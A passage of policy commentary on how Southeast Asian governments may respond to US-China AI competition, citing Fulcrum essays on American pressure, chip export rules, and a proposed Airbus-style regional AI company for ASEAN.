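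In Fulcrum's *US-China AI Competition*, Ryan Hass, a former White House official, argued that overbearing American pressure might push Southeast Asian countries towards Chinese AI. The November rule is a good test of his prediction. Chips are harder to replace than models, so governments angered by the pressure may still buy much the same hardware for now.

Tobias Burgers and Tran Thao Nguyen propose in Fulcrum that ASEAN members hedge together by agreeing on common rules and building shared chip and cloud capacity. They borrow the idea of a regional AI company modelled on the European aircraft maker Airbus. But ASEAN decides by consensus, and its members want different things from the two leaders. The Philippines needs American help at sea, Cambodia relies on Chinese money, and Malaysia and Indonesia compete for the same data centres. In September 2026 ASEAN had no position on Pax Silica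 or WAICO.
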